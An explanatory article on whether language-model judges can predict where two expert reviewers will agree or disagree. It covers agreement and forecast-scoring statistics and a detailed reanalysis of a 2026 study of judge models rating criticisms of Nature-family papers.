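# Can Language Models Predict Where Expert Reviewers Will Agree or Disagree?

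## What it means to predict expert agreement, and how such predictions are scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now assess work that only human specialists used to assess, such as scientific manuscripts and answers to medical questions. The artificial intelligence conference AAAI ran an AI reviewer on all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 2026). A judge model is a model that assesses a piece of work, or someone's criticism of that work, in place of a human assessor or alongside one.

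Developers usually check a judge model by comparing its labels with those of experts, but experts disagree with one another. The AI conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021, and both times one committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. When experts disagree, no model can match all of them, so some researchers have begun asking models to predict whether experts will agree. How good these predictions are depends on exactly what the model has to predict and how researchers score its answers.

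### Judging an item and predicting a verdict

A review item is a single criticism of one aspect of a paper, such as the complaint that a study lacks a control group. A judge model may decide for itself whether the criticism is correct, predict what most experts would say about it, or predict whether two experts who read it would give the same answer. These three tasks are easy to confuse because one answer often fits more than one of them.

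Judging whether a complaint is correct is a different task from predicting whether experts will agree about it. Suppose 95% of the specialists in a field would endorse one complaint and 60% would endorse another. A model that answers "correct" both times gives the majority's answer, but it doesn't distinguish the first complaint, on which nearly any two experts would agree, from the second, on which almost half of all pairs would split. A model may also rate a complaint as mistaken and still predict that most experts would accept it. Kim and colleagues asked their models for both a judgement and a prediction, but their instructions barred a model that rated a criticism correct from predicting that both experts would call it incorrect.

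The model predicts the joint verdict, meaning what two experts said about the same item, including whether they differed and on what. The prediction can be wrong in two ways. In a wrongly predicted agreement, the model predicts the same label from both experts but they disagree, so a contested item passes as settled. In a wrongly predicted disagreement, the model predicts a split but the experts agree, which uses up some expert time if somebody then sends the item out for a second look.

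Predicting where experts will disagree helps projects decide how to use their time. Few projects can have a specialist review every item, and *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a way of sending experts the hard cases, using disagreement between models as the signal. Predicting disagreement also matters because a contested label is a poor standard of truth. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) scored eight commercial models as judges of toxic comments, both against a single label per comment and against all the labels that raters found reasonable. Mistral Small ranked first when several labels could count as reasonable, but seventh when each comment had to have one. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which ranked first under single labels, was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small. *Quantifying and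 Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) treats predicting disagreement as its own task, and tries to infer from a text alone how widely people's ratings of it will spread and whether they will take opposing stances.

### Measuring agreement between two experts

In the study by Kim and colleagues, two scientists independently labelled each of 908 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Both said "correct" on 743 items, both said "not correct" on 36, and they disagreed on the other 129. Percent agreement, the simplest measure, is (743 + 36) / 908, or 85.8%.

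A forecaster can match that agreement rate by predicting "they will agree" every time. The accuracy that comes from always predicting the most common outcome is called the constant-guess baseline, and a useful predictor has to beat it. The agreement rate is also high in large part because the experts usually chose "correct". Of their 1,816 labels, 2 × 743 + 129 = 1,615 were "correct", a share of 0.889. Two people who each labeled items at random, choosing "correct" at that rate, would still agree on about 80% of them.

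Chance-corrected measures try to account for agreement that would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, the two most relevant here, differ only in how they estimate chance agreement. Both subtract that estimate from the observed agreement and divide the result by one minus the estimate.

| | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.858 | 0.858 |
| Figure for chance | 0.889² + 0.111² = 0.803 | 2 × 0.889 × 0.111 = 0.197 |
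| Result | (0.858 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) = 0.28 | (0.858 − 0.197) / (1 − 0.197) = 0.82 |

(Strictly, kappa uses each expert's own rate of saying "correct". The table gives both experts the pooled rate, which turns kappa into a close relative, Scott's pi. The result matches the kappa of 0.28 that Kim and colleagues report.)

Kappa defines chance agreement as how often two experts would agree if they labeled independently at their usual rates. The more lopsided those rates, the higher the chance agreement and the larger the deduction. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumed instead that a rater is certain about some items and flips a coin on the rest. Chance agreement then arises only where at least one of the two raters has flipped, and a flip produces agreement half the time. Nobody can observe how many items involve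 a flip, so Gwet approximated their share by 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of "correct" labels. In the example this comes to 0.39, and half of it is the 0.197 in the table. Under this formula, lopsided labels imply little coin-flipping and so a small deduction.

When there are two labels and both raters use them at the same rates, the amounts that kappa and AC1 subtract for chance agreement always add up to one. This is because kappa subtracts an expected rate of agreement and AC1 subtracts an expected rate of disagreement, as Vach and Gerke (2023) explain in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. If the scientists had used both labels equally often and still agreed on 85.8% of the items, kappa and AC1 would both have been 0.72. With agreement held at that level, kappa falls and AC1 rises as one label becomes more common than the other.

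Statisticians disagree about whether kappa or Gwet's AC1 deserves more trust. In one of the examples Gwet uses to support AC1, two raters judge whether 125 people have a trait. Both say yes for 118 people, they differ on seven, and they never both say no. They agree 94.4% of the time, yet Scott's pi, a coefficient similar to kappa, is −0.03, which implies slightly less agreement than expected by chance. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that this paradox begins when one label covers about 60% of cases, and recommends AC1 above that level. Critics reply that such data contain hardly any evidence on whether the raters can tell a yes from a no. Kraemer and colleagues, quoted in *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), remarked that high reliability is very difficult to achieve when the subjects are nearly all alike. In an example from Vach and Gerke that counts against AC1,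 two raters each say yes to 90% of items but never say no to the same item, so they disagree as often as those rates allow. Kappa is then −0.11, while AC1 is still 0.76.

The same weakness makes the AC1 of 0.82 less impressive. Two scientists who ignored the papers and said "correct" at a rate of 0.889 would reach an AC1 of 0.75. Kim and colleagues describe 0.82 as "almost perfect", using a verbal scale that Landis and Koch devised for kappa in 1977. Vach and Gerke argue that this scale should not be applied to AC1, and *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that Landis and Koch conceded its bands were arbitrary even for kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) restates the objection more generally, arguing that switching from kappa to AC1 introduces a different model of chance without repairing the old one. A common compromise is to report both, a practice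 that *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes in recent language research with very uneven labels.

Kappa, unlike AC1, can also be read as the proportion of variance in the labels that comes from differences between items. Suppose each item has its own share of experts who would endorse it, and the two scientists answer independently. If that share were 0.889 for every item, pairs would agree on 80.3% of items. They agreed on 85.8%, and the extra agreement must come from differences between items, with nearly all experts accepting some and disagreeing about others. A kappa of 0.28 means that these differences account for about 28% of the variance, and the rest is variation between experts judging the same item. A forecaster therefore has some information for predicting which items will split experts, but not much.

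### Scoring a forecast

Kappa and AC1 measure agreement among experts. Forecasts of that agreement need other measures, and the most informative of these require a probability. A model can give a stated probability by writing out, for each item, the chance that two experts will disagree. Researchers can also compute a probability by asking a model the same question many times and counting the answers.

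A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often splits occur, so that, for example, about 70% of the items it gives a 70% chance of a split do split. A common measure of this is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, one sorts the forecasts into bins by probability, finds the gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency of splits in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. If a model gives 100 items a 0.9 chance of a split and 75 of them split, the gap is 0.15. If it gives another 100 items a 0.6 chance and 60 split, the gap is zero. The expected calibration error over all 200 items is 0.075.

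The Brier score is the average squared difference, across items, between the stated probability of a split and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a split and 0 for an agreement. Leznik (2026) gives the formula in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 0.25.

| Item | Stated chance of a split | Outcome | Squared difference |
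|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | split | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.6 | agreed | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.3 | split | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.1 | agreed | 0.01 |

The Brier score here is 0.90 / 4, or 0.225. It is a proper scoring rule, so exaggerating a forecast does not improve its score on average. When the true chance of a split is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 1 has a worse expected score of 0.30.

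AUC (area under the curve) depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen disputed item has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen undisputed one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. There are four such pairs in the table. Item 1 ranks above items 2 and 4, and item 3 ranks above item 4 but below item 2, so the AUC is 3/4. Halving every probability in the table leaves the order and the AUC unchanged but worsens the Brier score to 0.294.

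None of these numbers is enough on its own. Reviewers split on 129 of the 908 items, or 14.2%, so a forecaster who gave every item a 14.2% chance of a split would be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score would be 0.122, far better than in the small table, but only because splits are rare in these data. The AUC would be 0.5, and the forecasts would be no help in choosing which items to send to a specialist.

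When a model gives only a class label, such as "the experts will agree", its accuracy doesn't show how well calibrated it is. Suppose two models label the same 100 items identically and get 80 right, but one attaches a probability of 80% to every answer and the other 99%. They are equally accurate, but the first is well calibrated and the second is badly overconfident. Kim and colleagues asked their models for written reasoning and one of ten labels describing the joint verdict, but not for a probability, so the calibration of those models can't be determined from their accuracy figures.

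Calibration also depends on what counts as the outcome. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) gives the usual definition for votes, which is that answers winning 60% of the votes should be right 60% of the time. This assumes that each question has a right answer. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) examined what happens without one, using a dataset in which 100 people had judged the logical relation between two sentences. They constructed an ideal predictor that outputs the exact vote shares for every item. It always picks the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is only about 75% because people disagree about these sentences. Measured against the majority label, its calibration error is 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model.

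Baan and colleagues then corrected the ordinary model with temperature scaling, a standard adjustment that sharpens or flattens all of a model's probabilities together. The model's calibration error dropped to 0.03, but its average distance from the human vote shares barely moved, from 0.26 to 0.22. A model can thus look well calibrated about the majority label and still misestimate how divided people are. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) presents the vote shares themselves as an alternative target. Forecasting whether two experts will split also avoids the problem, because they either split or did not, regardless of who was right about the paper.

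### What a panel of two can reveal

Whether two experts agree depends partly on chance. Let p be the share of experts in a field who would endorse an item. Two experts drawn at random both endorse it with probability p² and both reject it with probability (1 − p)², so they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)² and split with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.8, the chance of agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Even with the exact value of p, the best forecast is agreement, which would be wrong on 32% of such items. These errors come from which experts happened to be on the panel, so a closer reading of the paper would not remove them.

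Under this formula, the chance of agreement is 0.82 at p = 0.9, 0.58 at p = 0.7 and 0.5 at p = 0.5, its minimum. So on a question with two possible labels, even a perfectly informed predictor that had to answer "agree" or "split" would never have reason to answer "split". Its accuracy would be no higher than the constant-guess baseline, and its information would show only in the probabilities it assigned, such as a 32% chance of a split for one item and 10% for another. A split can be the better guess in two cases. With three labels, the chance of agreement can fall to one third. Two particular experts may also be more likely to split than to agree if one is habitually strict and the other lenient, but the predictor can use this only if it has their identities.

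Predicting probabilities does not make a perfect score possible either. Suppose that all experts would endorse every item in one half of a collection, and that 80% would endorse each item in the other half. A predictor that knew these shares exactly would reach an AUC of only about 0.80, because most pairs of experts would still agree on items in the second half.

Larger panels show much more clearly how divided experts are. On an item with p = 0.8, two experts give matching labels 68% of the time, but five experts are unanimous only 33% of the time. Matching labels from two people are therefore weak evidence that a field has settled a point. In about 6% of the cases where two experts agree on such an item, both hold the minority view. The observed share of endorsements can only be 0, 50 or 100% with two votes, whereas with 100 votes per item, as in the data that Baan and colleagues used,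 it has a standard error of four percentage points at p = 0.8.

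## Predicting the joint verdicts of two scientists on reviews of Nature-family papers

The 908 criticisms in the example above come from a May 2026 study by Kim and colleagues. They mainly wanted to compare AI-written reviews with human-written ones, so they needed scientists to rate both. The rating took 469 hours, and Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could do it instead. As a secondary test, they asked three judge models to predict the joint verdict of two scientists on each criticism. The models agreed with a single scientist nearly as often as another scientist did, but they were much less accurate at predicting the joint verdict. Both results look weaker when compared with guessing the same verdict every time.

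### The papers, the reviews and the scientists

Kim and colleagues chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 38 in the physical sciences, 30 in biology and 14 in health. They had up to three human reviews of each manuscript, because the journals had published the referees' reports. The AI models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3.0 Pro (Google) then reviewed the same manuscripts. Each could raise at most five criticisms per paper. The researchers split the human reviews into single criticisms by hand, and the full collection contained 2,960 review items.

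The 45 scientists who rated these items worked at 25 institutions. About half were faculty members, and nine were doctoral students. Each scientist saw a list of ten papers and picked those they felt qualified to assess. They had written guidelines but no training session, so some of their disagreements may come from reading the rating scale differently rather than from different views of the science.

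For 27 of the papers, two scientists independently rated every item, producing the 908 doubly rated items, 568 written by human reviewers and 340 by AI. All the joint-verdict results use these items. Each pair rated about 34 items per paper on average, so one unusually strict scientist could cause many splits on the same paper. The 908 items therefore carry less information than 908 independent observations would.

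### Three questions and ten joint verdicts

The scientists answered up to three questions about each item, in a fixed order. The first was whether the main point of the criticism was correct and clearly stated. Under the guidelines, they were to choose "not correct" if they had even slight doubt. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-quality paper ignored a known bias in climate models. A scientist called this factually incorrect and cited the lines where the paper describes its correction for the bias.

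If a scientist marked an item correct, they then rated it significant, marginally significant or not significant. Marginally significant items included typos and points of style. A criticism can be accurate and still matter little. For example, one of GPT-5.2's criticisms was that a particle physics paper didn't document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The scientist who rated this item agreed that the details were missing, but explained that researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such material internally and have no obligation to publish it.

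The third question was whether the criticism had enough evidence behind it. Scientists answered it only for items they had marked correct and at least marginally significant.

Kim and colleagues combined the two scientists' answers into a single label with ten possible values.

| Joint verdict | Outcome | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say correct and significant, with sufficient evidence | agree | 277 | 30.5% |
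| Both say correct and significant, with insufficient evidence | agree | 2 | 0.2% |
| Both say correct and significant, but differ on evidence | split | 20 | 2.2% |
| Both say correct and marginally significant, with sufficient evidence | agree | 74 | 8.1% |
| Both say correct and marginally significant, with insufficient evidence | agree | 4 | 0.4% |
| Both say correct and marginally significant, but differ on evidence | split | 13 | 1.4% |
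| Both say correct but not significant | agree | 55 | 6.1% |
| Both say correct, but differ on significance | split | 298 | 32.8% |
| Both say not correct | agree | 36 | 4.0% |
| They differ on correctness | split | 129 | 14.2% |

The two scientists disagreed about something on 460 of the 908 items (50.7%), counting all four verdicts that record a split, although they agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time. Of the 460 splits, 298 were over significance.

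Many of the 298 splits over significance were mild. Both scientists reached the evidence question on 583 items, and they had given the same significance rating on 390 of these. On the other 193, one scientist must have chosen "significant" and the other "marginally significant". In the remaining 105 splits, one scientist called the item not significant.

The label records only the first question on which the scientists disagreed, so it omits some disagreements about evidence. The published agreement rate of 88.0% on the evidence question implies about 70 disagreements, but the table shows only 33. The other 37 or so are on items where the scientists had already disagreed about significance.

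### The models' own judgements

The judge models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all newer than the models that had written the reviews. Each could open the manuscript, its figures, supplementary files and any code, and search the web. Kim and colleagues blocked the publishers' websites so the models couldn't find the published papers or the referees' reports.

Each model first answered the three questions itself. The researchers compared its answers with the first scientist's, and used the second scientist's agreement with the first as a human baseline.

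| Match with the first scientist | Correctness | Significance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second scientist | 85.8% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 56.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.0% | 56.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 54.0% | 87.4% |

(The study's appendix describes the correctness scores as covering only the 779 items on which the two scientists agreed. On those items the second scientist would match the first every time, so the 85.8% must refer to all 908.)

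Kim and colleagues concluded that the models perform at or near the level of human agreement, and used this to justify an AI judge in their benchmark for AI reviewers. The figures support the claim that the models agree with a scientist about as often as a second scientist does. They are weaker evidence that the models can tell good criticisms from bad ones, because 88.9% of the scientists' correctness labels were "correct". A judge who always answered "correct" would therefore match a scientist 88.9% of the time, averaged over the two. By the same measure, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 86.6% (87.9% with the first scientist and 85.3% with the second), and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged 82.2%.

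The second scientist's 85.8% is also lower than the score from always answering "correct", but that doesn't mean the scientists had no skill. A judge who always answered "correct" would miss all 36 criticisms that both scientists rejected. Rejecting bad criticisms is a large part of the job, but finding them raises percent agreement only a little.

The evidence question has the same problem. The published agreement statistics imply that about 92% of the scientists' answers were "sufficient", while the models matched the two scientists on average 88% to 90% of the time. Answers on significance varied more, and the models were three to six points below the second scientist. The models also matched one another far more often than they matched either scientist.

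### The instructions for predicting a pair of scientists

Kim and colleagues gave all three models the same prompt. Each model worked through all the reviews of a paper in one session and wrote four to six sentences of reasoning per item. It first gave its own labels for correctness, significance and evidence, and then had to argue against them.

The prompt tells the model that disagreement between experts is common and "not a rare edge case". If the model has labelled an item correct, it must argue against the item as a sceptical expert would. If it has labelled the item not correct, it must defend the reviewer. If the opposing case seems plausible, the model predicts that the scientists will differ on correctness, and the prediction ends there.

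Otherwise the model does the same for significance. It argues that a significant item is really marginal, or the reverse, and predicts a split over significance if the argument seems plausible. It checks whether the evidence is borderline only if it predicts agreement on both questions.

For example, a reviewer may complain that a study lacks a control group. If the model finds no control group in the paper, it labels the complaint correct. It then looks for an objection to the complaint, and may note that the study compares each patient before and after treatment, which some experts would accept as a substitute. If the model finds this objection plausible, it predicts that the scientists will disagree about correctness, without assessing whether they would disagree about significance.

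Under this procedure, a model predicts disagreement when it finds a plausible opposing argument, even if a second scientist is unlikely to hold it. A clever reader can find a plausible objection to many criticisms that nearly every specialist would accept. Because correctness is judged first, a model that finds objections easily will predict many splits over correctness, although the scientists split this way on only 14.2% of items. Kim and colleagues did not publish how often each model predicted each verdict, so the size of this effect is unknown.

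The prompt also requires the prediction to be consistent with the model's own final labels for correctness, significance and evidence. The model can revise its first label in response to the opposing argument, but if it keeps a label that both scientists reject, its prediction will be wrong. The ten-class score therefore partly measures how well the model judges the paper, even though the task is to predict the scientists' judgements.

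The models were also given a more lenient standard than the scientists. The scientists' guidelines asked them to reject an item over any slight doubt about its main point. Under the models' prompt, which omits this rule, an item is still correct if its core concern is valid and only a supporting detail is wrong. Some of the models' errors in predicting the scientists' verdicts may come from this difference.

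### Accuracy on the joint verdict

Claude Opus 4.7 predicted the exact joint verdict on 44.3% of items, GPT-5.4 on 30.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 29.0%. Kim and colleagues say the task is much harder than judging the items, and that Claude's result is "far above the 10% random baseline".

Ten percent is a very low baseline. It is the score from guessing each of the ten verdicts equally often, even "both significant, with insufficient evidence", which occurred only twice in 908 items. Guessing at random in proportion to how common each verdict is would score 23.4%.

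Always answering "both correct, but they differ on significance" gives an even higher baseline. It would be right on 298 items, or 32.8%. This figure is calculated from the published distribution of verdicts, and the study does not report it as a baseline. GPT-5.4 was right on about 273 items and Gemini 3.1 Pro on about 263, both below this baseline. Claude Opus 4.7 was above it, with about 402 items right.

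| Exact joint verdict predicted | All items | Written by humans | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-probability guessing | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Always "differ on significance" (calculated) | 32.8% | 32.9% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.3% | 40.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.1% | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.0% | 26.1% | 33.8% |

Kim and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. If the items were independent, the standard error of the gap between a model and the constant guess would be at most about three percentage points. Claude's lead of more than 11 points is much larger than that, even if the grouping of items by paper makes the true uncertainty larger. The other two models score about three and four points below the constant guess, which is too small a gap to show that they are worse than it, but there is no sign that they are better.

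Claude beat the constant guess by about seven points on human-written criticisms and by almost 19 on AI-written ones. Gemini also did better on AI-written criticisms, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on them. Kim and colleagues don't explain these differences. A constant guess could score higher on AI-written criticisms than the table shows, because some other verdict may be more common among them. The published tables don't break down the ten verdicts by human or AI author.

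Familiarity with a model family's writing is not an obvious explanation either. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.9% on criticisms written by Claude Opus 4.5, lower than its score on all AI-written items. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on its own family's criticisms (39.6%) than on all AI-written items, and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on both (29.1% on its own family's).

A score of 44.3% may be better than it sounds, because even a forecaster who knew exactly how expert opinion was divided would often be wrong. Suppose all experts accept a criticism as correct and well evidenced, but 60% call it significant and 40% call it marginal. Two randomly chosen experts will both say "significant" with probability 0.36, both say "marginal" with probability 0.16, and differ with probability 0.48. The best prediction is that they will differ, and it will be wrong 52% of the time.

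In this example, a split is the best prediction even though the experts are slightly more likely to agree than to differ, because the ten-class label divides agreement among several verdicts, each of which can be less likely than a split. Forecasters therefore have good reason to predict splits on this task, and a low score doesn't show whether they predicted too many or too few. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because nobody knows the true shares of opinion behind the 908 items.

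A more serious problem is that ten-class accuracy doesn't isolate the ability to predict disagreement. A forecaster who gave the right verdict on every item where the two scientists agreed, but never predicted a split, would be right on 448 of 908 items (49.3%). This forecaster would beat Claude Opus 4.7 without any ability to tell disputed criticisms from undisputed ones. Claude's lead over the constant guess shows that it extracts useful information from the papers and criticisms, but not whether that information helps it predict splits or only the verdict scientists reach when they agree.

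A table of predicted verdicts against actual ones would help to settle this by showing how often predicted disagreements occurred. The overall score also treats all errors alike. If a model predicts that both scientists will find an item significant and well evidenced, and they differ only about the evidence, the prediction counts as a complete miss, just as it would if both had rejected the item.

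### What the study did not measure

The models gave no probabilities, so the study can't show how well calibrated they are or whether they would rank disputed items above undisputed ones. The ranking matters more for deciding which items to send to a second expert. Kim and colleagues describe some of the wrong predictions as confident, but they had no numerical measure of the models' confidence.

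Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the study has no human ceiling for the ten-class task, because no scientist tried to predict a colleague's verdict. Specialists might do much better than 44.3%, or no better. The closest available evidence is how well people predict their colleagues' judgments in other settings.

Each joint verdict also rests on only two people, so a split may come from one dissenter in a nearly unanimous field. A model that predicted agreement on such an item would be marked wrong, even though most experts do agree. Having more scientists rate even a small sample of the items would help to separate these cases from real prediction errors.

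The results also come from a single prompt. Kim and colleagues did not report a version without the devil's-advocate step, or one that let the prediction differ from the model's own labels, so the prompt may account for some of the gap between the models and the constant guess.

Newer models have since replaced all three judges. The project's website, CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, summarises how the AI reviewers compared with the human ones but lists no joint-verdict scores for later models. *PremiseCheck* (2026), by other researchers, uses the scientists' correctness labels to test fact-checking in peer reviews.

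## Where the predictions about scientists went wrong

Accuracy scores don't show why the models misjudged the scientists, so Kim and colleagues examined the errors of one judge model, GPT-5.4, and left the other two for later work. They sampled 50 wrongly predicted agreements and 30 wrongly predicted disagreements, and also read through GPT-5.4's mistaken judgements of the criticisms themselves.

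"Can Language Models Predict Where Expert Reviewers Will Agree or Disagree?" reports that GPT-5.4 predicted agreement too readily when a fact in the reviewed paper answered part of a criticism, and disagreement too readily when a criticism depended on a judgement about methods. The paper's explanation is that scientists often agree about methods because they share standards that the model lacks. The published cases fit this explanation, but most of them also fit simpler ones.

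### When a fact answers part of a criticism

One wrongly predicted agreement concerns a paper about a blazar, a galaxy whose central black hole sends a jet of matter almost straight towards Earth. Astronomers often estimate the power of such a jet from its radio emission, using a scaling relation, a formula fitted to a range of known objects. A reviewer objected to the paper's calculation of jet power. GPT-5.4 found that the paper used a different scaling relation from the one the reviewer described, so it rated the criticism incorrect and predicted that both scientists would do the same. One did, but the other gave the reviewer credit for a broader concern, that scaling relations for low radio frequencies may not suit a measurement at a high frequency.

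Kim and colleagues do not name the paper, but their description fits *Evolving parsec-scale radio structure in the most distant blazar known* (An, Mohan and colleagues, 2020). An and colleagues observed a blazar at 15 gigahertz. Because the expansion of the universe has stretched its radio waves about 6.5 times, the blazar emitted them at nearly 100 gigahertz. In the published version, they warn that their scaling relations have a large scatter, partly because the relations come from very different kinds of object, and that the uncertainty in the jet's power may be larger than stated. If this is the right paper, a reader could easily check which relation it used, but that would not settle whether the relation was reliable for this blazar.

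The devil's-advocate step in the prompt should have helped GPT-5.4 avoid this error, because it required the model to consider charitable views like the one the second scientist took. The published account does not show whether GPT-5.4 missed this view or judged it implausible.

Kim and colleagues call a similar pattern the partial-evidence trap. The model finds something in the paper that partly addresses a concern, then judges the whole concern invalid. They blame this for 41 of the 54 items on which the two scientists agreed but GPT-5.4 got correctness wrong.

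In one of these cases, a reviewer asked the authors to give the sample size, n, for every analysis "in a consistent manner" and to confirm that their statistical models grouped measurements by patient. GPT-5.4 found that the Results section usually gave n and that the methods accounted for the grouping, so it labelled the criticism not correct. Both scientists labelled it correct and marginally significant. The paper did report n inconsistently, which was the reviewer's main complaint.

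In another case, GPT-5.4 and the scientists differed over what counts as an ablation study, an experiment that removes parts of a system to find out how much each contributes. A paper about a machine-learning system called MUSE attributed the system's predictions to information from within molecules and from between them. A reviewer complained that the paper had no ablation study to support this. GPT-5.4 judged the complaint inaccurate and pointed to figures that compared MUSE with a variant called MUSE-Joint. Both scientists called the complaint correct and significant, because comparing two versions of MUSE does not isolate what each kind of information adds.

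The figure of 41 probably overstates the role of partial answers. It is the total number of criticisms that GPT-5.4 rejected and both scientists accepted, and Kim and colleagues give other reasons for some of these rejections, such as a reviewer's vague wording. Whatever the reasons, GPT-5.4's rejections were unreliable. It also rejected 23 of the 36 criticisms that both scientists rejected, so where the scientists agreed, 41 of its 64 rejections were wrong.

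The true number of errors may be higher than the 54 that Kim and colleagues count. GPT-5.4 matched one scientist's correctness labels on 82.0% of the 908 items and the other's on 82.4%. On the 129 items where the scientists differed, it must have matched exactly one of them. These figures imply about 97 errors on the 779 items where the scientists agreed. Kim and colleagues do not explain why their count is lower.

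Each of these errors also made the joint verdict wrong, because the model's prediction had to be consistent with its own label. GPT-5.4 got the joint verdict wrong on about 635 items, so 54 such errors account for less than a tenth of its failures, and 97 would account for about 15%. Most of the rest must have come from misjudging where the scientists would disagree, or how they would rate significance and evidence.

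### What splitting a criticism into parts would change

Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge model break each criticism into claims and check them one by one. Here is how that might look for the three examples.

| Criticism | Separate claim | Does the paper answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sample sizes | Every analysis should report n | Partly: the Results usually give it |
| Sample sizes | The paper should report n consistently | No |
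| Sample sizes | The statistical models should group measurements by patient | Yes: the methods describe this |
| Ablation | The paper has no ablation study | Partly: it compares versions of MUSE |
| Ablation | The paper does not show what each kind of information adds | No |
| Blazar | The paper uses a particular scaling relation | Yes: it uses a different one |
| Blazar | Low-frequency relations may not suit a high-frequency measurement | No |

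The unanswered request for consistency is central to the criticism of the sample sizes. A model that checked this request separately would have reason to label the criticism correct, and could then predict that both scientists would call it correct and marginally significant, as they did. The same applies to the ablation study, where the unanswered claim is the one that matters for the paper's conclusions.

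In the blazar case, the reviewer was wrong about one claim and had a reasonable point about the other. Scientists may disagree about which is the main point. Suppose 60% of specialists would accept the criticism because of the broader concern and 40% would reject it because of the factual mistake. Two of them would split 48% of the time, and both would reject it only 16% of the time, so a split is a much better forecast than the joint rejection GPT-5.4 predicted. Both would accept it 36% of the time, but that 36% is divided among several joint verdicts, depending on how they rate significance and evidence.

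However, a list of claims is not enough to predict the verdict. The criticism about sample sizes also mixed answered and unanswered claims, and both scientists accepted it. The model would also have to estimate how much weight scientists give each claim.

Splitting criticisms could also make a model too lenient, since a longer list of claims gives it more chances to find something valid. GPT-5.4 already accepted 13 criticisms that both scientists rejected, and these often used precise technical language. In one, an AI reviewer wrote that a paper's method was mathematically impossible because it tried to recover absolute abundances from relative ones. The scientists rejected this criticism because the method included a correction for the problem. Kim and colleagues did not test whether splitting criticisms would reduce the total number of errors.

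### When the model expects a split and the scientists agree

The main example of a wrongly predicted disagreement comes from a medical paper. A reviewer questioned whether a positive predictive value (PPV) of 1.7% was useful in clinical practice. PPV is the share of positive predictions that turn out to be true. If a tool with this PPV flags 1,000 patients, about 17 of them will have the predicted outcome.

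PPV depends on how common the outcome is as well as on the quality of the tool. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 patients will develop a disease, and a test detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. The test flags 16 patients who will develop the disease and 998 who won't, so its PPV is 16/1,014, or about 1.6%. Doctors would face more than 60 false alarms for every patient the test correctly flagged.

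GPT-5.4 predicted that the scientists would disagree about the reviewer's concern, because the paper's scope might justify such a low PPV. Both scientists accepted the concern. Kim and colleagues do not quote the scientists' reasons, but conclude that the model gave too much weight to the paper's possible defence and too little to a standard the scientists shared.

The paper is probably *TransformEHR* (Yang, Mitra and colleagues, 2023), although the study does not name it. TransformEHR is a model that predicts diagnoses and other outcomes from patients' health records. Yang and colleagues cite 1.7% as the minimum PPV for a suicide-prevention tool to be cost-effective. Their model's PPV for intentional self-harm was 8.8% among the tenth of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder whom it rated at highest risk.

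Accepting a threshold of 1.7% may be reasonable, because if self-harm is very costly, a cheap intervention may pay for itself even when most of the patients who receive it would never have harmed themselves. But Yang and colleagues also report that about 1.9% of the patients in this group harmed themselves, so flagging every patient without a model would give a PPV of 1.9%. A tool could therefore pass the threshold in this group without distinguishing high-risk patients from the rest.

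Both scientists may have accepted the concern because specialists in medical prediction are used to comparing PPV with how common an outcome is. Commenting on another criticism of the same paper, one of them mentioned writing the paper on Doctor AI, an earlier model that also predicts diagnoses from health records.

### Standards that specialists share

GPT-5.4 predicted disagreement too often on questions about methods. Kim and colleagues attribute this to field standards, meaning things that specialists treat as normal or required, often without writing them down. If nearly all specialists apply the same standard, they will agree about a criticism even when an outsider can see arguments on both sides. A model that hasn't learned the standard may predict that they will disagree.

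Some of the model's errors about significance support their explanation. In battery research, Coulombic efficiency is the charge a battery gives back divided by the charge put into it. An AI reviewer complained that a paper presented efficiencies above 100% as a sign of good performance without properly estimating the uncertainty. GPT-5.4 rated the criticism significant because efficiency was one of the paper's main results. Both scientists rated it not significant, since battery researchers know that values slightly above 100% are a common measurement artefact.

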